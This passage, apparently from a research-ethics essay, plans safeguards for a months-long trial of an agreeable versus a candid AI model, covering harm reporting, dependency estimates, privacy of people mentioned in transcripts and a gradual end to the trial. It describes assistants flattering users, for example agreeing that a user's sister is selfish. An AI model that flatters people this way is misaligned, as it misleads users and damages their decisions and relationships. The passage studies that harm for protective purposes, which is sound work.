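Kirk and colleagues' safeguards are a useful starting point. Two bodies approved their research, one at the UK AI Security Institute and one at the University of Oxford. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants received educational resources each week and, at the end, an explanation of the research and information about relationships between people and AI.

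The button would be less useful in a trial that varies how readily the assistant agrees with users. Kirk and colleagues' participants pressed it only for technical problems, which suggests the study caused little sudden harm. But people seldom experience flattery as harm. Someone whose assistant has spent months agreeing that her sister is selfish has no reason to press the button. She might also say she enjoyed the study, as 93.2% of participants did. Monthly questions about major decisions, and reports from relatives, are more likely to reveal this kind of damage.

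Weekly education poses a different problem, because 26 lessons over half a year on the risks of AI advice could teach people in the agreeable arm to discount everything their assistant said. The trial would then measure the effects of the lessons as well as those of the assistant. Giving both arms the same general information about where to find support would interfere less.

Close supervision is also easier when conversations are short, scheduled and limited to a menu of topics, as they were for Kirk and colleagues' participants. It is harder in a trial of everyday use, where someone may have a fight at midnight and then talk to the assistant for two hours.

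Their results can help a board judge how much harm to expect. In 23.0% of participants, sadness about the conversations ending rose over the month while enjoyment of the assistant fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a friendly assistant instead of a cold one, one additional person showed it. If an agreeable assistant had the same effect compared with a candid one, an arm of 1,340 people would contain

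1,340 / 23 ≈ 58

additional cases. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and some of the sadness came from the approaching end of the trial. Still, a committee that approves the trial should know that the expected number is in the dozens and have a plan for helping these people.

### Transcripts and the people in them

Participants may reveal a great deal about themselves. Those in the four-week trial averaged 68.2 on a 100-point scale of how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts with the assistant. Participants will also reveal things about people who never agreed to take part. A woman's transcripts, for example, may mention her sister's drinking, debts or affair.

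Under US rules, a person can count as a research subject if researchers hold identifiable private information about them, even if someone else supplied it. The issue drew attention around 2000, after a father objected to a twin study at Virginia Commonwealth University because its questionnaire asked his daughter about his health. Federal regulators investigated and temporarily halted research there. An ethics committee can waive consent for people whom participants mention if the risk to them is minimal, but researchers then have to keep it low.

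The simplest protection is to replace names and places before anyone analyzes the text, and to keep the key in a separate system. For most questions, researchers need only labels, such as whether the assistant agreed and whether the user was describing a quarrel. They can restrict the full text to people who review alerts or check the labels, and delete it on a fixed date. If the researchers also survey the sister, they must never let her answers reveal what the participant said about her, or the reverse.

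A less obvious risk is that participants' conversations could be used against them in court. In a divorce, for example, a husband's lawyer might seek six months of conversations about him. US researchers can obtain a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable research records from most legal demands. It would not necessarily cover a participant's own copy of the conversations, and the consent form should say so.

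### Ending the trial

People can grieve for a lost assistant. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that they had lost a friend, and others said the change had disrupted their work. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on, and that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies.

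OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some of those users protested again, so notice evidently does not prevent grief, though it gives people time to prepare. The protests are not a measure of how common such grief is, because people who did not mind had no reason to post. GPT-4o was also the model behind the flattering update of April 2025, and participants in an agreeable arm may likewise miss their assistant more than those in a candid one.

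Separation distress rose toward the end even in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a six-month trial should end gradually. Participants would complete the main survey before learning the end date. For the next four weeks, they could use both the assigned assistant and an ordinary one on the same platform. Researchers should not secretly make the assigned assistant more ordinary each week, because a participant might think that a trusted adviser had turned against her. People who leave early under a staggered design should get the same four-week transition.

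When the trial ends, participants should be able to take a summary of their preferences to another assistant. Velez and colleagues used similar handoff documents in the other direction. The summary should leave out the assigned assistant's opinions. Otherwise, a note that a participant's sister is selfish, for example, could keep influencing advice from a product outside the trial.

*Debriefing* means telling participants afterward what the researchers did and why. It should be specific, because learning that an assistant flatters does not necessarily undo its influence. In the social media pilot, eight weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, people who had heard only the favorable case were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Participants in a trial of personalities could choose a few of their own conversations and see how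 the other assistant would have replied. A woman who stopped speaking to her sister on the agreeable assistant's advice might find the candid reply painful, so she should be able to decline or to read it with a counselor.

Debriefing participants right away conflicts with the plan to measure lasting effects at month 9. Once people know that their assistant flattered them, some will reconsider what it told them, and the month 9 survey will measure the combined effect of the assistant and the debriefing. Researchers could debrief a random half of each arm immediately and the other half after the survey, which would also show whether debriefing works. The delay is acceptable only if the consent form mentioned the possibility and the monitoring board has found no sign of serious harm. Anyone whose assistant endorsed something dangerous should be told immediately, whichever half they are in.
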